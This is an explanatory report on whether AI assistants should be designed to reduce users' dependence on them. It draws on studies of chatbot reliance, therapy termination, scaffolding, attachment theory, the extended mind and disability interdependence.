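# Designing AI assistants that reduce their users' dependence on them

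## What dependence on an assistant means, and how other helpers end their help

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions, write text and code, and converse in everyday language. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults use such a chatbot and roughly a quarter use one every day. Many of these people could do the same things without help, but others could not, or no longer can. This raises a design question that tutors and psychotherapists have faced for much longer: whether a helper should plan from the start for the day when the person can manage alone.

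An assistant becomes obsolete for a user when that person no longer needs it for a particular purpose. A student may stop needing help with algebra but still use the same assistant every day for French.

### Use, reliance, dependence and overreliance

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States and 2,800 from India. Imagine two people caught in that outage who each consult an assistant about twenty times a day, and whose activity logs from the week before look almost the same. One is a translator who uses it to check idioms and draft invoices. She gets out her dictionaries, works more slowly and delivers the job the next morning. The other runs a shop and uses the assistant to word his messages to suppliers, to decide what to order,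 and to calm himself down at night. He reloads the page for an hour, leaves the messages unsent and sleeps badly.

Real users differ in much the same way. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to go four working days without large language models, the programs that power these assistants, and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. An engineering undergraduate and a content creator both used them more than twenty times a day, but on a questionnaire about depending on such tools for practical purposes, scored from 6 to 36, the student scored 26 and the content creator 16. An English teacher who used them only six to ten times a day also scored 26.

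During the four days, the student gave up on tasks such as organizing information. She told the researchers that she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The content creator, like some other participants, felt that work she finished alone was more her own, though she too had tended to try a second chatbot rather than ask a person. Participants generally found the four days frustrating. The study had only ten volunteers, whom the researchers picked for heavy use, so it cannot show how common either pattern is, but it does show that how often people use an assistant is different from how much they depend on it.

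This report distinguishes four terms. *Frequent use* refers only to how often someone uses an assistant. *Reliance* means using an assistant for something one wants done, whether or not one could manage without it, so the translator and the shopkeeper both rely on theirs. *Dependence* is reliance that, when interrupted, leaves the person distressed or unable to function in that area. The shopkeeper depends on his assistant for supplier messages and for his evenings, and perhaps for nothing else. *Overreliance* is reliance that harms the person because they accept wrong output, lose some of a skill they need, or have come to use the assistant compulsively or exclusively.

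Dependence and overreliance can occur separately. A blind man who has an assistant read his letters aloud may depend on it, since they go unread during an outage, without losing any skill or coming to any harm. The translator would be overrelying on the assistant if she accepted a wrong idiom and sent it to the printer, even though she copes well when the service goes down.

How often someone uses a chatbot is still some evidence of dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent. They typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the rest typically used one several times a week. The rank correlation between frequency of use and self-reported dependence was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the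 rankings match perfectly. The length of a single session did not distinguish the groups. Someone who uses a chatbot for a minute thirty times a day may therefore be more likely to be dependent than someone who uses it for one long evening, although questionnaires that try to measure dependence have their own problems.

Distress at losing access is the clearest sign of dependence, and it appears in conversation logs as well as in diaries. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on 3,850 conversations that a classifier had marked as showing moderate or severe reliance. In the severe cases, people consulted the AI about every major part of their lives. They worried about message limits and about losing their conversations, and they came back compulsively after announcing that they would act on their own. Some dismissed the alternatives, with one complaining that therapy "never fixed it for six years".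 Because the conversations were chosen for their signs of reliance, they show what serious dependence looks like but not how many users have it.

Overreliance is easier to define for factual advice than for emotional support. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers who study AI advice have a fairly clear threshold, which is that the user accepted output that was wrong or harmful. Emotional support has no wrong answer in that sense, and a threshold based on quantity would require somebody to decide how much comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues instead ask whether the reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. They treat harm as a separate question, so by their definition a person can show emotional overreliance before any harm appears. The definition above is stricter because it counts only reliance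 that does harm.

### What people depend on an assistant for

A person may depend on an assistant to get a task done, to make a judgment, or for emotional support. The young adults whom Milton and colleagues questioned described similar kinds of dependence. They wrote about handing over their learning, their decisions, and their social and emotional lives. One had "completely depended" on AI to pass a mathematics class. Others let a chatbot choose a restaurant or consulted it about work and health, and one knew a parent who had asked it to set the children's daily routine, including bedtimes.

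The same person can depend on an assistant in more than one of these ways. One participant felt unable to decide anything before talking to a chatbot and also felt obliged to talk to one when anxious. The distinction is still useful because an interruption has different effects in each case. Without help on a task, the person finishes late or does the work less well. Without help on a judgment, the person delays the decision or makes it with little confidence. Without their usual source of comfort, the person has to find another, perhaps in the middle of the night. The remedies also differ, since a lesson in algebra does little for someone who can't decide on a job offer.

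#### Handing over mental work

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid. People did this long before computers, using shopping lists to remember what to buy and calendars to keep track of appointments. Offloading is not harmful in itself, since it frees limited attention for other tasks. Whether it does harm in a particular case depends on whether the person needs the skill, whether the aid is accurate, and whether the aid will be available when it matters.

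Two participants in the study by Oh and colleagues, both of whom had handed over the writing of code, show how much the first of these conditions matters. A graduate student in computer science concluded from the four days that she was a researcher and not a developer, that she would probably never have to write code entirely on her own, and that learning to do so was a poor use of her time. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", which he attributed to copying code back and forth without understanding the code around it. Finding bugs is a large part of his job, so if his description of himself is right, he is overreliant. The graduate student is only offloading, unless her work changes.

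Such accounts are hard to interpret as evidence of lost skill. All ten participants believed that language models had got in the way of their learning, but Oh and colleagues interpret the gaps in their work as signs of adaptation, much as someone used to a dishwasher finds washing up by hand slow and irritating. Discomfort during an outage is consistent with both lost skill and adaptation. Distinguishing between them requires looking at *unaided performance*, how well a person does the task with the assistant switched off, and preferably comparing it with how well the same person did before.

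#### Emotional support

The best current figure for the United States comes from Gottfried and colleagues, who surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. They found that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in five adults under 30 do. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so roughly one in five chatbot users use them for this purpose.

Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they ask about different things or different people. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reported a share of just 2.7% among more than 24,000 school students in England, nearly all of whom were also getting help elsewhere. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey, reported a share at the high end, 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used AI to amuse themselves.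 If these users could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all. People can miss something a lot and still function without it, so even the 24% is not a count of dependent people.

Many people who receive emotional support from an assistant did not seek it. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the process to how friendships form at work. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being angry at a colleague, gets a warm reply, and says a little more next time. They say about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, a small share of a very large total. If they are right about how this starts, designers cannot neatly separate users who want a tool from those who want a confidant, because the same person may move from the first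 group to the second in an afternoon.

### How therapists and teachers end their help

Psychotherapists call the ending of a course of treatment *termination*. It is planned when the therapist and client prepare for it, and forced when outside events cause it, such as the therapist moving away or the insurance running out. Preparation can begin in the first sessions, when the two agree on the goals of treatment and therefore on how they will know when those goals have been met. Later, the therapist raises the ending some time in advance and may space the sessions further apart. They review what the client has learned and what to do if the original problem returns. They also talk about the ending itself, since the client is about to lose someone they may have told things they have told nobody else. AI users face something like a forced termination in a *discontinuation*, when they lose a service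 or it changes so much that they experience the change as a loss.

In teaching, *scaffolding* is temporary support that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone. The metaphor goes back to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study of how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid. The tutor handled the parts that were beyond the child and left the rest to the child, who could then finish a task "beyond his unassisted efforts". This is close to an idea of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who had drawn attention to the gap between what a child can do alone and what they can do with a more capable partner. Scaffolding is meant for tasks within that gap, because a child doesn't need help with what they can already do, and helping with something far out of reach amounts to doing it for them.

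Later researchers spelled out what separates scaffolding from help in general. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of such work, names three characteristics:

- **Contingency.** The tutor fits the help to what the learner has just shown. In its strictest form, *contingent support* rises after the learner fails and falls after the learner succeeds. A child who cannot join two blocks gets a more specific hint, and then perhaps a demonstration; a child who manages it gets a vaguer hint next time, or none.
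- **Fading.** Over a longer stretch the tutor reduces support as the learner shows that they can manage with less. A timetable that removes hints every Monday regardless of progress would reduce support without being contingent.
- **Transfer of responsibility.** The learner takes over the running of the task, including the decisions about what to try next and whether the result is right. This can lag behind fading. A pupil who no longer gets hints but still brings every answer to the teacher for approval has taken over the work and not yet the judgment.

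Behaviour therapists, who treat problems by changing what people do and practise, also worry that a skill may work only in the room where the person learned it. *Generalization* means that a skill carries over to other settings, people and times. A man who has practised refusing unreasonable requests with his therapist has generalized the skill when he can also refuse his brother, at home, six months later. To bring this about, therapists can vary the situations and people during practice, set exercises between sessions, and withdraw their own prompts and praise so that the skill comes to depend on its ordinary results. Someone who rehearses a hard conversation with a chatbot faces the same difficulty, because the chatbot is patient and always available, and the person they need to talk to may not be.

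Tutors and therapists have an advantage over the designer of a general-purpose assistant because their pupils and clients have usually come to learn something or to get better, so their help has a natural end. A person who asks an assistant to reformat a spreadsheet has not agreed to a goal like that and may only want the spreadsheet.

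## The view that an assistant should work toward not being needed

Some therapists, teachers and AI researchers think that good help should leave people no longer needing it. On this view, someone who turns to an AI assistant for help with algebra, or with a bad month, should end up better able to manage without the assistant. The idea is most developed in psychotherapy, where it shapes treatment from the first session.

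### Patients who become their own therapists

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured and usually short treatment in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025) report in *Termination of psychotherapy*, a review of research on how therapy ends, that CBT practitioners typically bring up the end of treatment at the start. They ask patients to estimate how long they will need, and they keep mentioning the planned ending. Other schools have been less hopeful about endings. The reviewers read Freud as doubting that anyone could complete an analysis.

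In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, a manual for practitioners, Beck (2011) advises therapists to explain early on that they want to teach patients "to become their own therapist". Principles that Beck published in 1995, which Wills reproduces in a guide to the method, use much the same wording. So do training slides from the Center for Deployment Psychology (2024) on cognitive processing therapy, a form of CBT for post-traumatic stress. The slides also state the expectation behind this aim, that people can and will recover.

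In Beck's account, the patient gradually takes over the therapist's job. At first the therapist often proposes the exercises for the week. By the last phase the patient sets the agenda, suggests solutions, takes notes and devises the exercises. The patient then holds "self-therapy sessions" alone, with a list of questions about what went well, whether they did the exercises, whether they are seeing a current problem realistically, and what trouble the next few weeks may bring. Beck suggests holding these sessions weekly at first and eventually once a year, but says that many patients don't keep them up.

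A patient can be their own therapist in this sense and still go back for help. Beck describes a man who came for a booster session (an occasional appointment after treatment ends) when his girlfriend had just left him. At the time of the breakup he believed about 90% that he was unlovable, and by the session he had talked himself down to 50 or 60%. He knew techniques for examining the thought further but had assumed they wouldn't help, so the therapist's main job was to get him to use them again.

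The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, requires psychologists to end therapy once it is "reasonably clear" that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by it (Standard 10.10, in the version that took effect in January 2017). Where they can, psychologists must first counsel the client about the ending and suggest other providers if appropriate. The APA's draft revision, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would extend the duty to psychological services generally and to cases where continuing might do harm. The revision was still under way in August 2026, according to an APA convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*.

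This duty is narrower than Beck's aim because it requires psychologists to stop treatment when the need has gone, but not to make the need go away. A therapist who comforted the same patient every week for ten years and taught them nothing might comply with it, as long as the patient still needed the comfort and benefited from it. Beck's aim also requires that treatment leave the patient with an ability.

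### Support that someone means to withdraw

Teachers apply the same idea through fading, which means withdrawing support as the pupil learns. The education researcher Roy Pea made fading a criterion for scaffolding, so support that is never withdrawn doesn't qualify, however useful it is. When a pupil always writes essays from a template, the ability to produce them belongs to the pupil and the template together. Pea called this kind of arrangement distributed intelligence. Under his criterion, a company can't call a permanent answering service scaffolding just because students use it, but the criterion doesn't show that permanent support is bad.

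Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, apply this view to AI in schools. They want developers to build support that will "retreat as student competence increases". In one of their examples, an assistant gives a student a template for the first paragraphs of an essay and none for the last ones. They don't object to students offloading routine work, but they worry about what they call cognitive surrender, in which the student also hands over the analysis that the exercise was meant to teach. They concede that knowing when to withdraw support is hard for human teachers as well as for AI.

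### Assistants as short-term collaborators

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that good collaborators know when not to help. They start from the example of a mentor whose student keeps asking for help with coding problems. A good mentor eventually notices that the student is only learning to ask, and sits down with them to talk about practice.

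They argue that current assistants are "short-term collaborators", extraordinarily helpful at the time "but indifferent to what that help does to the person receiving it". Their complaint is about how developers build assistants, optimizing them to give instant and complete answers. An assistant that does this well has met its target whether or not the user can later do the task alone.

Liu and colleagues found in experiments that people who had used an assistant did worse after losing it than people who had never had it, and in most comparisons gave up more often. They offer two possible explanations. The first is that getting answers in seconds makes people expect tasks to take less time. Working alone then feels like more effort, so asking becomes more attractive the next time, and the cycle repeats. The second is that people who never struggle with a problem alone don't learn what they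 are capable of, and so have less reason to persist.

Some proponents of this view want developers to consider what people can do without AI as well as what they can do with it. They doubt that a mode in which the assistant asks the user questions, or a limit on use, would be enough, because users would still be tempted to hand over the work.

### The argument and where it can fail

The clinical, teaching and AI versions rest on roughly the same argument:

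1. Some help is meant to leave the person with a capacity, such as solving equations or calming down after a row.
2. People acquire and keep that capacity by practising it.
3. Constant help takes the practice away.

If all three are true, constant help of this kind defeats its own purpose, and a helper who shares that purpose should reduce their help as the person's ability grows.

The first premise applies to only some kinds of help. It doesn't cover reformatting a spreadsheet for someone who just wants it done, or reading the blind man's letters aloud to him. Cases are harder when people disagree about whether the capacity matters. Liu and colleagues used fractions in two of their experiments. A calculator can do fractions, but they reply that a child who never understands fractions can't go on to algebra. That is a good reason for a twelve-year-old to practise, but not much of one for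 a fifty-year-old halving a recipe.

People can also disagree about which skills an assistant should help people build. Woollaston and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers should focus less on removing AI support and more on teaching students to use it reflectively. If students need to learn to work well with an assistant, they have to practise with one, and making it unnecessary is the wrong goal.

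The second premise is more plausible for lasting improvement than for immediate relief. Aaron Beck, who developed CBT, recalls in the foreword to the manual that he could lessen patients' symptoms almost at once by pointing out biased interpretations and suggesting more likely ones, and that training patients in these skills then helped sustain the improvement. Some distress also passes without such help or training. A student who is miserable for two weeks after failing an exam may feel better by the third without practising anything. Practice also cannot restore some lost capacities, such as eyesight.

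The third premise is the weakest as stated. It holds for an assistant that gives finished answers, but when an assistant plays a waiter for someone learning French, more help means more practice. Woollaston and colleagues describe an assistant that poses as a beginner and has the student teach it. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who said they had mainly asked for hints showed no decline, but they chose to work that way and may already have differed from the others.

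The premise should therefore say that help removes practice when it does the person's part of the work. With that correction, the argument often supports changing what an assistant does, and only sometimes supports having it do less. It still supports fading, or gradually withdrawing, hints and prompts, because they do part of the work too. A student whose assistant always asks why they chose a method may never learn to ask themselves. Reflection has to become the student's own habit, and Woollaston and colleagues warn that an assistant that manages too much of it may prevent that.

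The argument also assumes that people will practise when the help is reduced. They may give up instead, or open a different assistant, as some of the heavy users in the study by Oh and colleagues tended to do. A CBT patient knows from the first session that the therapy will end, and has usually helped to set the goals. Someone whose assistant suddenly starts replying with hints has not agreed to the change and can easily switch to one of several competitors.

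### Three strengths of the claim

How much this argument can support depends on what the assistant is supposed to become unnecessary for.

The most modest version of this view is that an assistant should work toward not being needed for a particular task. For example, a student might learn to solve quadratic equations and stop needing help with them. A teacher or designer can check this by looking at how well the student does without the assistant. A company couldn't tell from total usage whether its assistant was achieving this goal, because the same student may ask for help with calculus the next day.

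A stronger claim is that the person should stop needing help with **one episode of difficulty**. This is mostly what CBT practitioners have in mind. Beck's main example, a patient she calls Sally, has a single episode of depression and five goals, including better schoolwork, less anxiety about tests and more time with friends. Therapy can end when she has made enough progress on them, even if she comes back years later with another problem. The APA standard also fits this level, since it depends on whether the client needs the service now. An assistant that someone talks to every night during a divorce could aim to make the nightly conversations unnecessary, while the same person goes on using it for recipes.

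It is harder to tell when an episode is over than when someone can solve an equation. Even therapists and their patients often disagree. In one study that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, 44% of patients but only about 26% of therapists gave achieving goals as a reason for ending therapy. An assistant that sees only what a user chooses to type has less information than either of them.

The argument applies to one skill at a time, so it can't support the strongest claim, that an assistant should become entirely unnecessary to a person. Nobody has time to practise every skill. Someone determined to handle tax forms, contracts, foreign correspondence and medical questions alone would have little time left for the work they care about.

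The writers discussed here don't argue that an assistant should work toward not being needed. Liu and colleagues want people to remain able to work without AI, which is compatible with using it every day. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) include a "scaffold then fade" approach among their proposals for AI mental health tools, but they would rather keep some form of access open than end it completely, even with the best planning.

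Proponents of this view mostly have in mind learners and people with problems they can be expected to get over. Liu and colleagues are especially concerned about students with few academic resources, who they think may be the most vulnerable. Beck's manual uses a case of uncomplicated depression to teach the standard treatment. The view offers much less to a translator who uses an assistant to check idioms, or to a person whose disability is permanent.

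The junior developer who said he couldn't catch a bug falls somewhere in between. He is at work rather than in a course, but his job requires a skill he seems not to be practising, so the argument applies to him at least for that task.

### An assistant's time is not scarce

Someone could object that therapists end treatment largely because they have to, since time spent with a recovered patient is time that somebody on the waiting list doesn't get. On this view, designers who followed their example would be copying a limitation that their product doesn't have, because an assistant can talk to both people at once.

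The objection is correct that scarcity, one reason for ending therapy, doesn't carry over to assistants, but it is not the reason the profession gives. All three grounds in the APA standard for when psychologists must end therapy concern the client, and none mentions people waiting for treatment. A psychologist with no one waiting must still end therapy with a client who no longer needs it. In an interview with Psychiatric Times, Beck said that CBT in ordinary practice should not be limited to a set number of sessions. The interviewer had observed that such caps, which often come from insurers, force a substantial number of patients out before they have meaningfully improved. Scarcity tends to end treatment too early, while the aim of making patients their own therapists concerns what they can do by the time treatment ends.

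An assistant has no waiting list, so it can reduce its help slowly and offer more again after a setback. This availability also weakens part of Beck's case for self-therapy. She tells therapists to remind patients that self-therapy sessions are free and can be held whenever it suits them, but a free assistant offers both advantages too. Her other reasons still apply, including that self-therapy keeps patients' skills fresh and lets them deal with difficulties before these become serious.

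Because therapists' time is limited, their patients also get practice at coping alone without anyone having to plan it. A patient who sees a therapist for 45 minutes a week has more than 167 other hours to cope without one, and CBT therapists set exercises for that time. The shopkeeper who uses his assistant to calm down every night gets very little practice at calming down alone, unless he or the designer arranges time without it.

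## The view that lasting reliance can be healthy

People need more than practice to manage alone. Psychologists who study close relationships have found that people often act more independently when they are confident that someone would help them if they asked. The shopkeeper might sleep better if he knew the assistant would answer at three in the morning, even on nights when he didn't use it. Some philosophers, disability scholars and psychotherapists have other reasons to think a person can rely on a helper or a tool indefinitely without being worse off.

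### A secure base

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why children, and later adults, turn to particular people when they are frightened or hurt. As Mikulincer and Shaver (2020) explain in *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, Bowlby expected such a person to provide a safe haven, meaning comfort and protection in times of need. He also expected them to provide a *secure base*, from which someone can go off to work, play or learn, knowing that help is there if things go wrong. A toddler who explores a playground and glances back at her father now and then is using him as a secure base. Bowlby thought adults needed this too. In a passage reproduced in *The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post by a teacher of relationships research, he writes that part of a healthy personality is "to know on whom it is appropriate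 to rely".

The post *The Dependency Paradox* takes its title from the work of the psychologist Brooke Feeney. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (Feeney, 2007) reports two studies of couples that tested whether people become less dependent when their partner accepts their dependence at times of need. In the part that the post describes, one partner answered questions about how responsive they were to the other's needs. The other partner solved puzzles in a separate room and received instant messages containing hints, advice and sometimes whole solutions. An experimenter wrote the messages, but the person solving the puzzles believed they came from their partner. People with more accepting partners solved more of the puzzles on their own and were more likely to reject the help.

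Feeney also followed couples for six months. *The importance of relational support for attachment and exploration needs* (Feeney and Collins, 2019) reports that people whose partners had made themselves available during a discussion of an important goal were more likely to have achieved it by the end and had become more independent.

Feeney measured how far one partner accepted the other's dependence, not how often the other asked for help. The people who did best in her puzzle task turned help down. Her results therefore support keeping help available, but they don't show that using it constantly is harmless. The blog post goes beyond these results when it says that the more people depend on someone, the more independent they become.

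Cause and effect are also uncertain. The experimenter controlled the messages, but nobody can randomly assign people to partners who are accepting. Someone who copes well may be easier to live with, which would help their partner accept the occasional bad week.

Other evidence suggests that thinking about available help can make people try less hard. Scientific American's *The Partner Paradox* describes an experiment in which some students thought about how their romantic partner helped with their studies, while others thought about help with recreation or about something they liked in their partner. All of them then chose between a hard academic exercise and an entertaining puzzle, and those who had thought about help with their studies procrastinated more. Although general confidence in a partner may make people bolder, thinking about a partner's help with a particular task may make them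 put that task off.

How the partner helps also matters, and a good secure base mostly doesn't interfere. Feeney and Collins report that when spouses took over an activity or gave unneeded advice, the other person did worse at the task and their self-esteem and mood fell.

The psychologist Robert Bornstein and his coauthor Languirand argue in *Healthy Dependency* that too little dependency in relationships is as bad as too much, and recommend a flexible middle ground. Bornstein calls the two extremes overdependence and detachment. Overdependent people seek help and reassurance even when they could manage alone, while detached people can't bring themselves to ask even when they need help. People with healthy dependency ask when it makes sense and otherwise manage on their own. They needn't be distressed when help is missing, so healthy dependency is closer to reliance than to dependence. Researchers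 have developed questionnaires based on this distinction, but it matters here mainly because it shows that detachment is also a failure. If designers judged an assistant only by how little people used it, they would count it as a success when someone was too proud to ask what a hospital letter meant.

### Whether an AI system can be one

Attachment researchers already think some secure bases are not human. Mikulincer and Shaver discuss God and pets, among others. In one line of research, having a pet present, or just thinking of it, reduced owners' physical signs of distress and made them more confident in pursuing their goals, but only if they already felt secure in their attachment to the pet. People who expect others to let them down tend to expect the same of God and their pets. A responsive human partner can prove that expectation wrong by being there when needed. Mikulincer and Shaver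 think a symbolic figure such as God generally can't, because believers' image of God reflects the expectations they already have.

An assistant is somewhere in between, because it replies and its replies may be kinder than the user feared. Mikulincer and Shaver propose an app that would detect signs of distress and respond with, for example, a photograph or recording of someone who makes the user feel safe. They want researchers to test whether long-term use has lasting effects. In their proposal, the security comes from a person the user already knows, and the app is a reminder of that person. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else is in a different position.

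An assistant that responds patiently at any hour does much of what a safe haven does. A secure base also has to encourage people to go and do other things, and the assistant seems to be failing the shopkeeper in this respect, since he comes back with the same worry every night. A designer could try to change this, for example by having the assistant ask about the supplier he meant to phone. Studies of couples can't show whether that would work.

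The evidence is mixed even for dependence on human helpers. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) reviews the few earlier studies of patients who depend on their therapists and finds signs of both harm and benefit.

### Tools as part of a person's abilities

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend the more radical idea that a tool can be part of its user's mind. They start with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Everyone would call this process thinking if it took place in the head, and they see no reason to call it something else just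 because part of it takes place on a screen.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because he uses his notebook the way she uses her memory.

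"The Extended Mind" considers the objection that someone could take Otto's notebook away. It replies that a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory, and that sleep or drink sometimes interrupts it. What matters is that the information is usually there when the person needs it.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, it is odd to judge people by how well they do without their tools. They point out that when a person and a tool form a single system, removing the tool lowers the system's competence, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". On this view, testing Otto without his notebook shows only what he can do with part of his memory missing. Similarly, someone who writes poor code while their AI assistant is down may have lost no ability until the outage began.

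This is a good reply to anyone who treats every drop in performance after an assistant is switched off as evidence of harm, but a weaker one to Liu and colleagues, whose experiments suggest that having had an assistant also affects what people can do alone. A defender of the extended mind can still say that this effect matters little as long as the assistant remains available, but the argument then depends on predicting that people will keep their access.

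Clark applies the idea to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of their brains and whatever else is available, and that generative AI continues this. He also thinks people will have to get better at judging what to trust and when.

Not everyone accepts the argument. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim about Otto's beliefs more contentious than the claim that a calculator someone always carries could be part of how they think. But the case for lasting reliance on an assistant depends only on a claim like the one about the calculator, that what a person can reliably do with a tool counts among the things they can do.

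An assistant also differs from the notebook in an awkward way. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. Otto rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

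"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it regularly, can access it easily, automatically accepts what he reads in it, and consciously endorsed its contents in the past. The paper leaves open whether the fourth condition is strictly necessary. A heavy user of an assistant may meet the first two on most days. The third is safe for Otto largely because of the fourth, since he is trusting his own earlier judgment. But an assistant produces sentences its user has never seen, some of them wrong, and a person who accepts them automatically is likely to overrely on it. A translator therefore has good reason to check the idioms an assistant suggests, although by this test her checking makes the assistant less a part of her mind. Notes she wrote herself and stored in the assistant are much closer to Otto's notebook.

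### When the tool belongs to a company

Only Otto writes in his notebook, whereas a company can change how an assistant behaves for all its users overnight, raise the price or close the service. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. They also suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person". If so, a company that abruptly alters an assistant someone has built their working life around may owe that person more than notice of the change. The same reasoning counts against a company that quietly starts to withhold help to make its users more capable.

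Who owns an assistant also affects what kind of secure base it can be. In research on couples, Feeney and Collins report that people who worry about losing their partner sometimes help in order to win love or make the partner dependent. These selfish motives were associated with worse support, either unresponsive or overinvolved. The comparison is imperfect, but a company also gains when people keep needing what it provides. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it gains much more from a customer who feels unable to cancel than from an extra message.

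*Fostering Attachment Security*, another study of romantic partners, found that trust grew when partners' interests matched and they had clear information about each other, while situations of mutual dependence seemed to make people more anxious. Users of a commercial assistant can't be sure that either condition for trust holds, because they can't easily find out whether the company tuned the assistant's warm replies to help them or to keep them subscribed.

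None of this shows that people should avoid relying on companies' products, which include most medicines and nearly all spectacles. But spectacles keep working after their maker goes bankrupt, and an assistant might not. Lasting reliance on an assistant would be safer if users could move their data elsewhere, were notified of changes, and kept another way to do essential tasks.

Physical aids can also fail. In *Depending on Independence*, a researcher who uses assistive technology (equipment or software that helps disabled people do things) describes a potentially dangerous situation in which smart thermostats stopped working in winter. For someone who can't easily get up and light a stove, a backup is part of what makes reliance reasonable.

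### Independence as a goal

Designers of assistive technology have often aimed to let disabled people do things without anyone's help. Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, argue that this can misrepresent disabled people's lives and can even do harm when it is the only goal. Drawing on disability scholars and activists, they call independence a myth, because everyone depends on other people. For example, a sighted office worker depends on electricians, bus drivers and the people who print signs large enough for her to read, but people don't treat this dependence as something she should overcome.

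Bennett and colleagues offer interdependence as a complement to the traditional goal of independence, though some readers take it as a rejection of that goal. They also want researchers to notice how much disabled people contribute when they work with others to make something accessible. For example, a blind woman who describes the layout of a station to a sighted friend while he reads her the departure board is contributing as much as he is.

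On this view, a blind man whose assistant reads his letters to him has no duty to need it less. He wants to know what the letters say, and the assistant tells him. Evaluating how well he reads without it would only measure his eyesight.

The argument is less help to a designer who wants an assistant to replace the people around a user. Suppose a neighbour used to read a man's letters to him, and he used to look after her children on Thursdays. He may prefer the assistant because it is quicker and more private, but he does nothing for it in return. One-way help is part of what Bennett and colleagues want designers to look beyond. Research on how interdependence works in practice has also come from few places. Because earlier evidence was limited to the Global North, Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Help and The Social Construction of Access*, studied how people with visual impairments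 in India find their way around indoors.

Accepting that people may rely on aids doesn't settle which aid is best. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) gives the example of a visually impaired user who relies on an assistant and forgoes a support programme. The assistant may do everything the user asks, so any harm would come from missing what the programme offers, perhaps training in moving around safely or the company of people with the same condition. A study that compared the user's abilities before and after getting the assistant would not detect this harm, because those abilities haven't declined.

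Whether the user has lost out depends on what the programme would have offered. They may know about it and reasonably decide that two hours on a bus every week is too much, or they may never have heard of it because the assistant solved the problem that would have led them to ask. In the second case, an assistant can help by mentioning the programme. Making the assistant worse at reading labels might push a few people into the programme, but it would leave everyone else's labels unread.

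Even a good aid can have unplanned effects. *Depending on Independence* reports that early speech recognition software inadvertently retrained the writer's ability to write by hand, while a device for moving from wheelchair to bed gradually eroded a physical skill that had been hard to acquire. The device may still have been worth using if it saved time and strain, but the user might have wanted to know about the loss while there was still a chance to keep practising.

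### Conditions that last

Scaffolding assumes that the learner will eventually manage without it, but Otto won't. Alzheimer's disease progresses, so he will probably need more from his notebook each year, and support that adjusted to his failures and successes would tend to increase. For people like him, good help is maintenance, meaning continuing support that helps them live as well as possible when no cure is expected.

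*A New Look at Social Support* (Feeney and Collins, 2015) argues that we should judge whether people are thriving relative to their circumstances. Someone with cancer will probably be less well than someone without it, but a patient with caring people around them is likely to find more purpose and closer relationships than a patient without such support. By this standard, an assistant can be a success for someone who will always need it.

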